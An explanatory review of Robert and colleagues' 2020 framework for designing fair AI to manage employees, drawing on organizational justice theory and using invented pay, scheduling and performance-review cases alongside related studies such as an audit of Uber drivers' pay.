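# Lionel Robert on designing fair AI for managing employees

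## The 2020 paper and the theory of workplace fairness behind it

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, reward or discipline workers, tasks that human managers once did. Examples include a ride-hailing app that sends drivers to passengers and a program that draws up a shop's weekly rota and scores its sales staff. In *Designing fair AI for managing employees in organizations*, Robert, Pierce and colleagues (2020) set out a framework for building such systems that treat workers fairly. They took their idea of fairness from organizational justice theory, the body of research on how workers judge whether their employer treats them fairly and how they react.

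Lionel Robert, the lead author, studies how people work together through and with technology. The University of Michigan's *Lionel Robert* page lists him as professor of information and professor of robotics. His co-authors were Casey Pierce, then an assistant professor in the university's School of Information, and Liz Marquis, Sangmi Kim and Rasha Alahmad, then doctoral students there. The journal *Human–Computer Interaction* accepted their paper in February 2020 for a special issue on uniting that field with AI. The authors write for designers more than for lawyers or personnel managers. Researchers still cite the paper, as in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026).

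The paper opens with a 2016 survey in which 86% of executives planned to use AI to manage their employees. The OECD brief *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* covers current practice, based on a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% of managers reported that their firms had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average was 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and the figure for Japan was 40%. The definition is broad, as the OECD notes. A firm counts if it has any one of fifteen kinds of tool, even if the tool doesn't use AI.

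Employees report much lower figures. In Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), which uses 2024 survey data, 19% of employees in the European Union report that a computer program monitors their performance, 18% that one allocates their tasks and 10% that one sets their working hours. The figures can differ because a firm counts as an adopter even if it has one tool that affects only a few employees, and employees may not know about every tool.

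### The 2019 chapter

The 2020 paper's argument began in a short book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence, Employee Engagement, Fairness, and Job Outcomes* (Hughes, Robert and colleagues, 2019). The chapter starts from a distinction by the management theorist Douglas McGregor. A "theory X" manager gets effort out of people by directing and monitoring them and by rewarding or punishing what they do. A "theory Y" manager relies on job satisfaction, and so gives people more freedom and less supervision. Hughes, Robert and colleagues argue that AI management is theory X, "for better or for worse".

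Most of the examples come from Uber. The app assigns drivers their passengers, routes and drop-off points, which Hughes and colleagues class as control of behavior. Uber also controls drivers by outcome, since the app collects ratings and, according to the chapter, Uber could suspend drivers whose rating fell below 4.6 out of 5.

Control of this kind works only if workers go along with it, which depends on trust. Hughes and colleagues use "trust" to mean that employees accept being exposed to whatever the system decides because they expect it to turn out well for them. Suppose the app sends a driver a request to move across town to wait for riders. She has to weigh the fares she is fairly sure of where she is against a promise she cannot check. If earlier promises paid badly, she will start to ignore the app.

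Fairness supports that trust. According to research the chapter draws on, workers who find that they put in as much as a colleague but get less in return can change their view of the bargain, change how much effort they give, or leave. The authors conclude that an AI manager must convince employees that it is fair. They report no data of their own, so the Uber cases illustrate this reasoning but do not test it.

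In this argument, fairness matters because unfairness hurts the employer by reducing employees' effort and leading some to quit, a point Robert and colleagues repeat in 2020. By that reasoning alone, software would only need to seem fair. But in the 2020 paper they also call for organizations to check whether people in the same job who work the same hours get equal pay regardless of gender, race or age.

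### Three kinds of fairness

Distributive fairness is the fairness of outcomes, such as pay and promotion. It goes back to J. S. Adams's equity theory of the 1960s, in which people compare the ratio of what they get out of a job to what they put in with somebody else's ratio. Robert and colleagues say a worker can compare what she gets with the work she did or with what others get for the same work. In the first comparison, eight hours of work should bring eight hours' pay, not seven.

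Procedural fairness is the fairness of the process by which someone reaches a decision. The idea came from research on legal disputes. Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues (2001), in *Justice at the Millennium*, recount how John Thibaut and Laurens Walker found in 1975 that disputants would give up control over the verdict as long as they kept control over how they presented their case. Later studies repeated this "voice" effect many times. Gerald Leventhal then carried the idea over to organizations and widened it to six marks of a fair procedure. Take, as an invented example, a warehouse that pays a bonus according to how many parcels each packer handles:

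- Consistency: the same rule holds for every packer and from one month to the next.
- Bias suppression: whoever sets the target has no personal stake in who reaches it. (Robert and colleagues print this one as "unbiased suppression", which is confusing.)
- Accuracy: the scanner counts the parcels that people really packed.
- Correctability: a packer can get a wrong count put right.
- Representativeness: the warehouse takes the views of the packers into account, and not only those of the shift managers.
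- Ethicality: the scheme keeps to accepted moral standards, so it does not, say, rest on secret filming.

Robert and colleagues illustrate the second mark with the example of a fired worker. The procedure is fairer if she can appeal to a third party than if she can appeal only to the supervisor who fired her.

Interactional fairness is fairness in how the people in charge treat workers. Robert Bies and Joseph Moag introduced the concept in 1986, and researchers later divided it into two parts. The interpersonal part is whether the people in charge are polite and treat workers with dignity. The informational part is whether they adequately explain why they used a procedure or reached a result. The 2020 paper cites earlier research in which a large share of the injustices workers reported concerned how somebody had treated them.

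Researchers have long disputed whether these kinds of fairness are really separate. Colquitt and colleagues cite two workplace surveys in which ratings of procedural and distributive fairness correlated at .72 and .74, high enough to suspect that many people do not tell the two apart. Bies for a time withdrew his claim that interactional fairness was a third type. The kinds can also overlap in concept. If a company gives its staff more say in their appraisals, it has changed a procedure, but the staff may count the new system as an outcome they have won. However, when Colquitt and colleagues pooled 183 studies, they found that the kinds of fairness were moderately to highly related but that each helped to explain people's judgments of fairness. That seems enough to justify designing for each of them, though a change to one may still affect the others.

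There is good evidence that they interact. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reviewed results from 45 independent samples, some from laboratories and some from workplaces and courts. A fair procedure usually made more difference when the outcome was bad, and people usually reacted worst to a bad outcome combined with an unfair procedure. In one experiment they describe, Jerald Greenberg had people do clerical work and paid some of them less than their performance deserved. He also varied how sound the performance measure was and how considerately the experimenter behaved. Participants stole the most money when both the pay and the procedure were unfair.

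A clear and courteous process can soften a disappointing decision, which gives designers a reason to build one, but it can also keep people quiet about pay that really is too low.

The theory behind the 2020 paper concerns perceived fairness, which is workers' own judgment that they are treated fairly. That judgment can differ from what an outside check of outcomes finds. Colquitt and colleagues state that the field counts an act as just if most people perceive it to be so. Brockner and Wiesenfeld also study perceptions and set aside any objective definition of fairness. Robert and colleagues adopt the theory but add outside checks, so their framework contains two measures of fairness that can disagree.

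### Redress, and one worker's appeal

The three kinds of fairness describe what should have happened. Robert and colleagues use "justice" for what an organization does after it has failed to be fair, although most of the literature uses the two words interchangeably. Restorative justice, which has roots in the dispute resolution of indigenous cultures, aims to repair both the victim's loss and the relationship. The victim, the offender and the wider workplace agree on a remedy, and the offender returns to the group. Retributive justice punishes the offender in proportion to the offense. A neutral third party often decides the penalty, and the victim need not receive anything.

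An example in the paper shows how these kinds of fairness differ. A woman believes that her employer pays her too little, and she appeals. Suppose that she earns $50,000 and comparable colleagues earn $56,000 (these figures are not from the paper). The $6,000 difference is a question of distributive fairness. Whether the company has a fair way for her to appeal is a question of procedural fairness. During the appeal, her manager becomes rude to her because she made it, which is interactional unfairness even if she wins.

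Suppose the company finds she was right. It can raise her salary to $56,000 and pay her the $6,000 she lost in each earlier year, which is restorative, or penalize whoever caused the disparity, which is retributive. It can also do both, but doing only one would leave either her pay uncorrected or the manager unpenalized.

### What the literature review found

Robert and his co-authors then examined how far existing work on fair AI covered these types of fairness. In April and May 2019 they searched six databases, including Google Scholar and the ACM Digital Library, for papers that combined AI, fairness and work. The searches returned thousands of results sorted by relevance, and the team read down each list until they reached a page with nothing useful. This left 61 articles, of which they kept the 25 that dealt with AI fairness in an organization or workplace and that identified implications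 for design. Three researchers separately read every paper and assigned it to one or more of the types, then discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus.

| Type | Papers, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Distributive fairness | 18 (72%) |
| Procedural fairness | 12 (48%) |
| Interactional fairness | 6 (24%) |
| Restorative or retributive justice | 0 |

Nearly all the papers on distributive fairness compared outcomes between people or groups, using a mathematical definition or a legal standard. They rarely examined whether a person's reward matched their effort, although workers judge pay by both comparisons. Most of the papers on procedure were about automating an organization's existing process. Several warned that the organization should first make sure the process is fair, since software will otherwise repeat its faults.

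Robert and colleagues identified three gaps from this. Authors rarely said which kind of fairness they meant, and some defined it so loosely that it amounted to using data helpfully and limiting risk. Robert and colleagues argue that this vagueness led researchers to focus on outcomes, which are comparatively easy to measure.

The literature also paid little attention to the work setting. Respect and explanation may matter most on a platform where an app is the worker's main contact with the company, because there is no human supervisor to provide them. Distributive fairness may matter more in an ordinary firm, where colleagues can compare wages. This conjecture is plausible, but the review does not test it.

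The last gap was that nobody had considered redress, or what a system should do after it treats someone unfairly. Robert and colleagues hold that treating the person fairly from then on does not make up for the wrong already done.

These counts come from a small sample of 25 papers, and the authors do not report how often the three coders agreed before they talked. The counts also depended heavily on interpretation. Only five papers used the term "distributive fairness", and the authors placed the rest in that group themselves. Their text puts the rest at 14, which would make the total 19 rather than 18. Several of the 25 papers are also not closely related to managing employees, including one about child welfare services, one about airport checkpoints, and one about a dialogue system that negotiates with customers.

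The review found no papers that covered redress, but its method would have missed papers purely about remedies. A paper had to discuss one of the three kinds of fairness to be included, and the search terms did not include words such as "appeal" or "remedy". The review does show that none of the 25 design papers it covered on fairness at work discussed what happens after a failure, which is still a striking omission.

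Four of the included papers fit none of the types, although Robert and colleagues required each paper to discuss at least one. Two report what industry practitioners need, one reviews fifty years of research on fair testing, and one proposes adding data to make recommender systems fairer. Researchers doing this kind of work look for fairness in the training data or the model. Robert and colleagues made it a separate part of their framework, so one of their steps comes from computer science rather than organizational justice theory.

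The framework has four steps, which the paper calls "primary components". An organization first operationalizes fairness by deciding what it means for a given practice and how to measure it. It then checks the data and the model for bias, evaluates whether the results are fair, and redresses any unfairness it finds. Four affordances, or things a system lets a worker do or perceive, support these steps: transparency, explainability, visualization and voice. The paper applies the steps and affordances to three fictional cases, about a pay rise, a shift schedule and a performance review.

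## Choosing a definition of fairness, the data and the test: a pay decision

Bob and Sue manage departments at the same sales company. They have worked there for the same length of time and have similar education, skill and performance, but Sue spent six months of the last year on maternity leave. The company wants software to decide who gets a raise.

Robert and colleagues give no figures for this case, so the ones here are invented. Bob sold $1.2 million in twelve months, and Sue sold $660,000 in the six months she was at work. A raise requires sales of $1 million a year, so Bob gets one and Sue does not, although she averaged $110,000 a month and he averaged $100,000.

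If people made the decision, the company could tell its human resources staff not to count leave against anyone's sales record. Software needs more precise instructions, which the first three steps of the framework are meant to produce.

### Step one: what counts as fair pay

An organization starts by naming the management practice it wants to hand over to AI and the kind of fairness that practice should have. For Bob and Sue these are pay and distributive fairness. The company still has to choose which outcome to assess, since it could also look at vacation days, health coverage or chances of promotion. Robert and colleagues choose equal pay. They judge it in both of the usual ways, by comparing Sue's pay with her effort and with her colleagues' pay.

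The authors do not rank the kinds of fairness. They think the right choice depends on an organization's policies, priorities and culture. Later evidence suggests that pay comparisons matter on app-run platforms as well as in ordinary firms. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of gig workers in India, describes a protest by workers who said their pay had fallen while new hires earned more for the same work. Some workers whose pay had not changed joined in solidarity. So a platform can't assume that its workers don't know what others earn.

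A definition of fairness also has to specify whom the system should be fair to. Robert and his coauthors focus on fairness to workers in their framework, but leave "fair to whom?" as an open question. A system could be unfair to customers, for instance by charging women more than men, or workers and customers could be unfair to the company. They give Uber as an example of a conflict, since its software has to balance fairness to the driver against fairness to the rider.

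That example leaves out the company's own share. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, audited Uber's pay with the help of drivers and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. They used records of more than 1.5 million trips, which 258 British drivers had obtained from Uber under data protection law. Uber kept a fixed percentage of each fare in Britain until 2023, when it introduced "dynamic pricing", which varies the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately from trip to trip. Passengers then paid more, but drivers were no better off. Before its other costs, Uber kept an average of £8.47 for each hour a driver spent on trips from 2020 to early 2022, and £11.70 after the change. A designer who only balanced riders' interests against drivers' would miss that both could have a complaint.

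Suppose the company settles on fairness to its managers. It then needs a rule for dividing the money, and Adams's equity theory contains one. Applied to the raise alone, it reads:

Sue's raise ÷ Sue's contribution = Bob's raise ÷ Bob's contribution

The formula is hard to apply because it does not specify what counts as a "contribution". Newcastle University's *Equity Theory* points out that people differ in what they perceive as equitable. With Bob's raise at $6,000, Sue should get $3,300 if contribution means sales over the year, but $6,600 if it means sales per month worked.

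Late in their paper, Robert and colleagues write that Adams's theory and organizational justice theory promote fairness through equality, by which they mean treating everyone the same regardless of their needs. They contrast this with "equity", which in this debate means giving people what they need to succeed, and warn that the word has a different sense in the name of Adams's theory. The warning is useful, but their claim about equality still doesn't fit Adams's rule, which is proportional. As they say earlier in the paper, workers who contribute more receive more. The possible rules lead to quite different decisions about Sue.

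| Rule | Bob's raise | Sue's raise |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to sales over the year | $6,000 | $3,300 |
| In proportion to sales per month worked | $6,000 | $6,600 |
| Identical treatment: the same $1 million bar for both | $6,000 | $0 |
| By need | Depends on his circumstances | Depends on hers, such as new childcare costs |

The paper's remedy for Sue is to leave her months of absence out of her record. This treats the two managers differently, because it allows for a circumstance that Bob does not share. It is closest to paying managers in proportion to their monthly contribution. A company that took the passage on equality literally could hold both managers to the $1 million threshold and refuse Sue the raise.

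In *Caisse nationale d'assurance vieillesse des travailleurs salariés (CNAVTS) v Evelyne Thibault* (1998), the European Court of Justice considered a real threshold of this kind. A French pension fund gave some employees an extra 2% based on a yearly assessment, but guaranteed an assessment only to staff who had been at work for at least six months of the year. Thibault had been at work for about five months in 1983 and would have reached six without her maternity leave. The rule was the same for everybody, but the court held that refusing to assess her was direct sex discrimination. It said European law sought "substantive, not formal, equality". The ruling protected her right to an assessment but not to the extra 2%, and it does not cover how an employer should score someone who worked only part of the year.

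### Step two: the data and the model

Scoring that short year is a data problem. Robert and colleagues list four kinds of bias that can enter at this step, and all four could affect Sue.

Measurement bias comes from how something is measured. The paper's example is a performance score that partly reflects how well an employee gets on with the manager who rates her. In Sue's case, the company measures performance by annual sales, which also depend on how many months she was at work.

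The Uber audit gives a real example of how much the choice of measure can matter. Uber counts a driver as working from the moment she sets off to collect a passenger until the drop-off. A British employment tribunal also counted the time she spends logged in and waiting for a request, and the Supreme Court upheld its view. Binns and colleagues found that average hourly pay for 2020 to 2024, before costs such as fuel and insurance, was £29.46 by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's.

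Variable collection bias comes from the choice of what to record. Organizations often use the data they already have instead of waiting to collect what they need. If the company's files include annual sales but not months worked, a model can't calculate Sue's monthly sales rate from them.

Sample bias arises when the data do not represent the people the system will judge. Suppose the company trains its model on 400 past managers, only six of whom took a long leave. The model will probably fit people who worked full years much better than it fits Sue. The period the data cover can also introduce bias. If the company averaged sales over two years, and Sue had sold $110,000 in each of the 18 months she worked, her average would be $990,000 a year, and she would still miss the raise by $10,000.

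Model bias means that a model uses the wrong variables or gives them the wrong weights. Developers usually build these models to predict well, so they may include a variable such as race, age or gender because it correlates with the result, even if it doesn't affect the result. Deleting the gender column may not help, because other variables can act as proxies for it. Sue's leave meant fewer sales, sales meetings and training sessions, and women are more likely than men to take such leave. A model that scores all three would lower her score three times for the same absence.

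The company can't just delete the proxies either, because the raise is supposed to reward sales. Robert and colleagues suggest adjusting the data for time, so that leave does not count as unproductive. At $110,000 a month, Sue's sales come to $1.32 million for a full year, which is enough to meet the sales requirement. If she attended all six of the monthly meetings held while she was at work, her attendance is 100%.

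This is a sensible fix, but it has weaknesses that the paper does not discuss. Six months of data are weaker evidence of a manager's performance than twelve, and if Sue's six included the busiest season, her monthly rate would overstate her performance. Comparing her with Bob over the same months would remove the seasonal difference. The company also has to decide who gets credit for what her department sold while she was away. She gets none in the invented figures, but a manager who had spent the spring training a good team might reasonably object.

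The four biases overlap. The problem with Sue's annual sales is a measurement bias, and it is also a variable collection bias if nobody recorded the months she worked. The list is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a way to assign each fault to a single category.

### Step three: testing the result

An organization has to keep testing the decisions for as long as it uses the system. The authors say that to do this, it must decide whom to compare with whom.

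One of their tests compares the share of women who get a raise with the share of men. Suppose the company has 40 male and 40 female managers, and eight of the women, including Sue, took six months' leave. Half of the managers in every group sell at a monthly rate that deserves a raise, but none of the eight women who took leave reaches the $1 million bar. As a result, 20 of the 40 men (50%) and 16 of the 40 women (40%) get raises.

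That gap could prompt a review of the criteria, as the authors intend. But a difference of four people in groups this small could easily be due to chance, so a company that waits for a statistically significant result might do nothing. The gap could also disappear while the eight women still got no raise. If the other 32 women happened to sell unusually well and 20 of them got raises, the rate for women would be 50% too.

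Another test is whether the system treats similar individuals similarly. The result depends on how the company measures similarity. If it compares annual sales, Sue is similar to a manager who took twelve months to sell $660,000. Neither gets a raise, so the system passes. The system fails if the company compares monthly sales, because Sue is then similar to Bob, who does get a raise. A company that defined contribution badly in step one will therefore repeat the mistake when it tests the result.

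Robert and colleagues then suggest that employees who took a similar length of leave might be a more appropriate comparison group for Sue. This seems to be a mistake if it is the only test. It would show that the system treated her the same as seven women who were also refused a raise, so a system that marks down everyone who takes leave would pass.

The comparison does have a narrower use, and American law relies on something like it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Equivalent position* covers what an employer owes staff returning from leave under the Family and Medical Leave Act. If a raise depends on work performed, the employer must treat them as it treats people on equivalent leave that the act does not cover. It may refuse a payment tied to a goal such as "products sold" if the worker missed the goal because of her leave, unless it pays others on equivalent leave. This would prohibit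 a company from giving credit to a manager on sabbatical but not to a new mother, though it would allow the company to refuse both.

A better test is whether Sue would have got the raise if she had not taken leave and everything else had stayed the same. The European Court of Justice reasoned this way about Thibault, as do Robert and colleagues when they consider what the company owes Sue. At her monthly rate she would have got it, but this is an estimate because nobody can know what she would have sold. A related check for whole groups compares leave-takers with the colleagues who stayed, which is the comparison Sue needs. According to Lewis Silkin's *Pay Transparency Directive*, a law firm's guide to European Union rules, a joint pay assessment must report the share of women and men whose pay improved after they came back from leave, if their category of workers got an improvement while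 they were away.

Averages can also hide unfairness, as in the Uber audit. After dynamic pricing began, Uber's mean share of the fare stayed at 25%, which supports the company's public claim that its cut was stable. But its median share rose to 29%, and Uber took more than half the fare on some trips. Binns and colleagues also compared 114 drivers' records from the year before the change and the year after. Their average pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour. Per hour, 93 drivers earned less and 21 earned more, although the two groups had earned similar amounts before the change.

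The researchers found no clear difference between these groups in hours or experience. The drivers who maintained their pay had accepted a somewhat larger share of the trips Uber offered them. The audit can't show that dynamic pricing caused the fall, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers may have changed at the same time. The drivers were also volunteers, who may have had more trouble with Uber than most. Even so, anyone who checked only Uber's average cut would have found nothing wrong.

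### Whether workers see the difference

A system that scores better on a formal measure of fairness may not seem any fairer to people. *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (2025) tested an algorithm that divides tasks in teams of people and software agents. In simulations, the algorithm distributed rewards more fairly than a baseline by such a measure. Participants in the user study did not seem to notice the difference, and they appeared to find both algorithms unfair. However, they were judging as onlookers, and people with their own pay at stake might have been more likely to notice.

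Robert had studied workers' judgments of pay three years before the framework appeared. In *When Does More Money Work?* (2017), Ye, You and Robert asked whether higher pay improves work because people perceive it as fair. They recruited 152 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. They offered some people $1.00 for about eight minutes' work and the others $0.40. They ran one pay level at a time so that nobody would know what others got, and topped up the lower payments afterwards.

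Each person did two tasks. One tested effort by having them click a moving target button as often as possible in two minutes. The other tested attention with instructions to ignore the question on the screen and click the title instead. Participants then rated statements such as "My payment reflects the effort I have put into the task" on a five-point scale. The average fairness rating was 3.59 in the better-paid group and 2.92 in the other.

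Ye and colleagues report that higher pay improved performance on the clicking task through perceived fairness, but not on the attention task. In their result tables, after adjustment for age, gender and other traits, higher pay was associated with a fairness rating 0.75 points higher, and each extra point was associated with 5.61 more clicks. Multiplying the two gives a small effect of about four more clicks, on an average of 147. The test statistic for this indirect effect was 1.98, just above the usual cutoff of 1.96 for statistical significance.

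Overall, the better-paid group made an estimated 3.6 fewer clicks, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gain through perceived fairness was offset by a negative estimate for the rest of pay's effect, but that estimate was too uncertain to interpret. The extra 60 cents did not measurably improve performance on either task.

The evidence on satisfaction is stronger. Higher pay raised satisfaction by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and perceived fairness accounted for a little over half of that increase.

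Ye and colleagues assigned the pay but measured perceived fairness after the tasks, so people who had clicked hard or enjoyed themselves may have rated the pay as fairer for that reason. Participants also did not know what others earned, so the experiment covers only one of the comparisons in Sue's case, between her pay and her own effort. It has little bearing on how she would react to hearing about Bob's raise.

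Ye and colleagues suggest that designers show workers how a payment breaks down across the parts of a task. They note that this could make pay seem fairer "without actually increasing payment". If the pay is too low, the breakdown could improve ratings in a staff survey while wages stay the same.

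## Letting workers see, understand and contest decisions: work schedules and performance reviews

A pay breakdown, for example, can show workers how a system reached its result. Robert and colleagues group such features under four affordances, which they describe in general terms because particular features soon go out of date.

| Affordance | What the worker gets | Features the paper suggests |
|---|---|---|
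| Transparency | A view of which data the system uses, how it uses them and for what purpose | A private log-in to one's own data; a notice when the system collects data or the criteria change |
| Explainability | An account of a decision, or of how the system monitors work, in ordinary language | A chatbot that can discuss a pay or promotion decision |
| Visualization | Data in the form of charts, diagrams or animations | A graph of one's record over time; an "if/then" simulation |
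| Voice | A way to respond | Tools to flag wrong data, comment on a decision or rate how well one understands it |

An employee could use the simulation to see how parental leave would affect her chance of promotion. If the company treats leave fairly, that chance should hardly change, so the simulation could expose the fault in Sue's case. But it could also deter people from taking leave if the company releases it before fixing the model.

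There are two measures of whether the affordances work. Interpretability is how well employees understand the system's decisions and processes, and it applies to the first three affordances. Employees who can't understand a decision will struggle to tell whether it was unfair, let alone contest it. Input influence applies to voice, and covers whether workers can give feedback and believe it can change what the system does.

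Employees can believe they influence decisions when they rarely do, so a company should count how many decisions change as well as survey employees. Suppose employees flag 200 shifts in a year and managers change three of them. A survey could still find that most employees feel heard, especially if every flag gets a quick and friendly acknowledgment. To measure interpretability in scheduling, Robert and colleagues suggest either asking employees or counting their weekly errors in following the procedure. The error count seems more reliable, since people can think they understand a rule when they don't.

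Transparency can also conflict with coworkers' privacy. Sue can't judge her raise without knowing what comparable managers got, but they may not want her to know their pay or whether they took leave. Sharing averages protects their privacy only in large groups. If Sue and Bob are the only two managers at their level and the average raise is $3,000, Sue, who got nothing, knows that Bob got $6,000. People who complain need privacy too, so that nobody can identify and target them. Robert and colleagues recognize both problems but leave the question of how to balance transparency and privacy to future work.

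### Brandon's shifts

Brandon works in a shop for an hourly wage plus commission, so he wants the busy shifts. His manager, Charles, makes the weekly schedule based on when employees are available. Company policy forbids favoritism, but Charles sometimes gives another employee, Dennis, better shifts because he knows more about Dennis's constraints.

The company first has to check its procedure against Leventhal's six criteria for fair procedures, then ask whether software can carry it out. A human scheduler may know who lacks reliable transport or has to look after children, even if no policy mentions it. Robert and colleagues suggest that people and AI work together where a procedure needs such knowledge. In Brandon's case, though, they limit the software to the hours employees enter.

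That would end Dennis's advantage, but it would also discard information needed to make a good schedule. The shop could instead ask all employees about the kinds of constraints that Charles knew about only in Dennis's case. It would then hold records of their childcare problems, and an honest explanation to Brandon of why Dennis got Saturday might reveal Dennis's.

When both men are available for the same hours, the system needs a rule for choosing between them. Robert and colleagues mention assigning peak shifts at random or giving them to whoever has sold more in the past. They give no figures, so suppose the two men share one busy and one quiet shift a day, five days a week. A busy shift brings 40 customers and a quiet one 15. Both men sell to one customer in five and earn $10 a sale.

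In the last week of Charles's schedule, Dennis had four of the five busy shifts and made 35 sales, while Brandon made 20. A system that assigns shifts by past sales now gives Dennis all five, so he makes 40 sales and Brandon makes 15. Because Dennis sold more, the system gives him the busy shifts again every week after that. He earns $400 a week in commission and Brandon earns $150, although they are equally good at selling. Brandon serves only 75 customers a week, so he would have to sell to more than half of them to match Dennis's sales.

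The argument for this rule is that strong sellers bring in more revenue at busy times. Here the rule adds no revenue, because the two men make 55 sales between them however they divide the shifts. Ranking them by sales per customer would show that they are equal.

Random assignment gives each man an average of $275 a week. But if the system tosses a coin each day, then in three weeks out of eight one of them will get at least four of the five busy shifts. Taking turns would avoid that. Neither method helps if Dennis is available only at busy times, because Brandon then gets all the quiet shifts.

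Brandon could exploit the same weakness by reporting that he is free only at busy times. If Dennis reports his hours honestly, Brandon gets every busy shift. Dennis then has a reason to do the same, and if both do it, nobody covers the quiet shifts. Robert and colleagues foresee this problem and also point out that the data might be wrong if somebody else entered the hours. The shop could require everyone to offer some quiet hours, but that would hurt an employee who can't work them.

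To evaluate the procedure, Robert and colleagues would check that:

- the system completes each step consistently, correctly and accurately
- everyone has a hearing before the decision
- someone can correct the procedure

The software could notify Brandon if he forgot to enter his hours, for example, or alert Charles to hours when the shop is closed. But the past-sales rule could pass all of these checks, because it is the same for both men every week and the sales figures are accurate. The shop would also have to count who gets the busy shifts.

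If the shop's only form of voice were a button for reporting wrong data, it would not help Brandon, because none of the data are wrong. He needs to object to the scheduling procedure itself, which Robert and colleagues would also let him do.

They suggest that Charles might approve each schedule before employees see it. This would bring back his knowledge of people's lives, but also the favoritism that the company wanted to remove. As a safeguard, the system would show when Charles approves or changes a schedule. They would also tell him in advance that everyone should have an equal chance at peak hours, instead of only penalizing him afterwards.

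### Adam's and Beth's reviews

The performance review case is about interactional fairness. Cathy manages Adam and Beth, and she is more lenient with Adam because she once had his job. She also misses some of their work, such as what Beth does at home after hours and Adam's contribution to a good working atmosphere. Software could assess both employees over a longer period and give Cathy less information to deal with. But it might have to monitor Beth at home to count her evening work, and Adam's effect on his colleagues may not show up in any data.

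The software could also overload Adam and Beth with information. Robert and colleagues follow earlier research on "polite" technology in proposing to give people only information that is necessary, truthful and relevant. They would let Adam and Beth choose which parts of their record to follow.

It can be hard to decide which information is relevant to a worker. Adam might want to see Beth's reviews to find out where he ranks. Robert and colleagues argue that this may not help him improve and would violate her privacy. Their objection is reasonable in Adam's case, but Beth has a stronger reason to see his reviews. If Cathy scores Adam leniently, Beth can discover it only by comparing his reviews with her own. If the company keeps reviews private, it should have someone else compare them.

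The other half of interactional fairness is respect. Robert and colleagues think a system may need to vary its tone and language for different employees. If its developers trained it mostly on people like Adam, it may seem inconsiderate to people like Beth. Adam might also feel disrespected simply because a machine gave him a bad review. Robert and colleagues conclude that only the workers can judge this part of fairness.

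In *Employees' Justice Perceptions and Trust in AI Systems for Performance Evaluation*, Nguyen and Connolly surveyed 291 people but left out interpersonal fairness because they considered it "not applicable" to AI used for reviews. That seems hasty, because a worker can feel insulted by how a company treats her even if no person delivers the message.

Robert and his four co-authors on the 2020 framework had already written a four-page paper on how Uber drivers experience the software that manages them. In *Impacts of perceived behavior control and emotional labor on gig workers*, Marquis, Kim and colleagues (2018) examined whether drivers' sense of being controlled affected their job satisfaction. They found that emotional labor, the effort of managing one's feelings and manner for customers, mediated the relationship. Perhaps drivers feel the app's control partly as pressure to stay pleasant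 with passengers. But the study was about control and satisfaction rather than fairness, and mediation alone does not establish cause.

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and IT identity*, Alahmad and Robert (2020) asked whether workers could identify with the software that replaces a manager, as some do with a human manager. On one day in April 2019, they surveyed 97 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers about how far they saw the platform as part of who they were and how well they did their jobs. The two scores correlated at .64.

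The abstract states that identifying with an AI system "does increase job performance", but the authors later acknowledge that a survey taken at one time can't show cause. Workers who do well on a platform may come to like it for that reason. The performance scores also came from the questionnaire, not from work records, so some workers may have given high ratings on everything. The researchers did not ask whether the platform treated anyone fairly.

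### Experiments on who decides, and how

The 2020 paper cites two experimental studies from 2018 on how people react to decisions by software. In the first, Lee's *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, 228 people in the United States each read one of four stories about a decision at work, made by either a manager or an algorithm. They then rated how fair the decision was from 1 to 7.

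| Decision | Manager | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning factory maintenance | 6.21 | 5.90 |
| Calling in a café worker at short notice | 3.96 | 3.61 |
| Choosing job applicants to interview | 5.78 | 4.20 |
| Evaluating call-center staff | 6.11 | 3.39 |

Only the differences for hiring and evaluation were statistically significant. Lee had expected people to find the algorithm fairer in those two cases because it would seem less biased, but many doubted that a computer could judge a person's tone of voice or how people deal with each other. Most of those who read the café story objected to the short notice, whoever had given it. Some added that an algorithm would not know how far the worker had to travel or what plans he had made, though Charles might.

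The experiment does not show that people find software as fair as a manager at scheduling. On average, fewer than 30 people read each version, and the results are compatible with a difference of more than a point in the manager's favor. Lee told participants that the algorithm acted without human intervention, so she did not test how people respond when Charles or Cathy has the final say. She ran the experiment in 2016, and people's views of what computers can judge may have changed since then.

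In the second study, Ötting and Maier tested whether a fair procedure still matters when a machine makes the decision. They ran two experiments, with 149 and 145 people, which Universität Bielefeld's *Artikel zur Wichtigkeit prozeduraler Gerechtigkeit in Mensch-Maschine Interaktionen* (2018) summarizes. A human team leader, a humanoid robot or a computer allocated new tasks in one experiment and training places in the other, using either a fair or an unfair procedure. Ötting and Maier expected the procedure to matter most with the human and least with the computer. The procedure's fairness affected people's attitudes and behavior in both experiments, but they found no sign that the effect depended on who decided. With about 25 people in each condition, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

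These results are compatible with Lee's. People may trust a manager more than software to judge their performance and still want both to follow a fair procedure.

The outcome of a decision can matter more to people than who made it. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues told 329 people that either a lecturer or an AI had allocated their university course topics, although the allocation process was the same in both cases. Participants' perceptions depended on whether they got a favorable topic, not on who they were told had allocated it. A course topic matters much less than a job, so the study does not show that employees would be equally indifferent to whether a person or an AI dismissed them.

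Tian, Claudy and colleagues (2023) studied people's reactions to job rejections in *Exploring the Role of AI Explanations in Delivering Rejection Messages*. Without an explanation, participants found rejection by an AI less fair than rejection by a human resources manager. Explaining the AI's outcome had a stronger effect than explaining its process. This suggests that Brandon would benefit more from hearing why he didn't get Saturday's shift than from a general account of how the scheduler works, though a rejected applicant may react differently from an employee.

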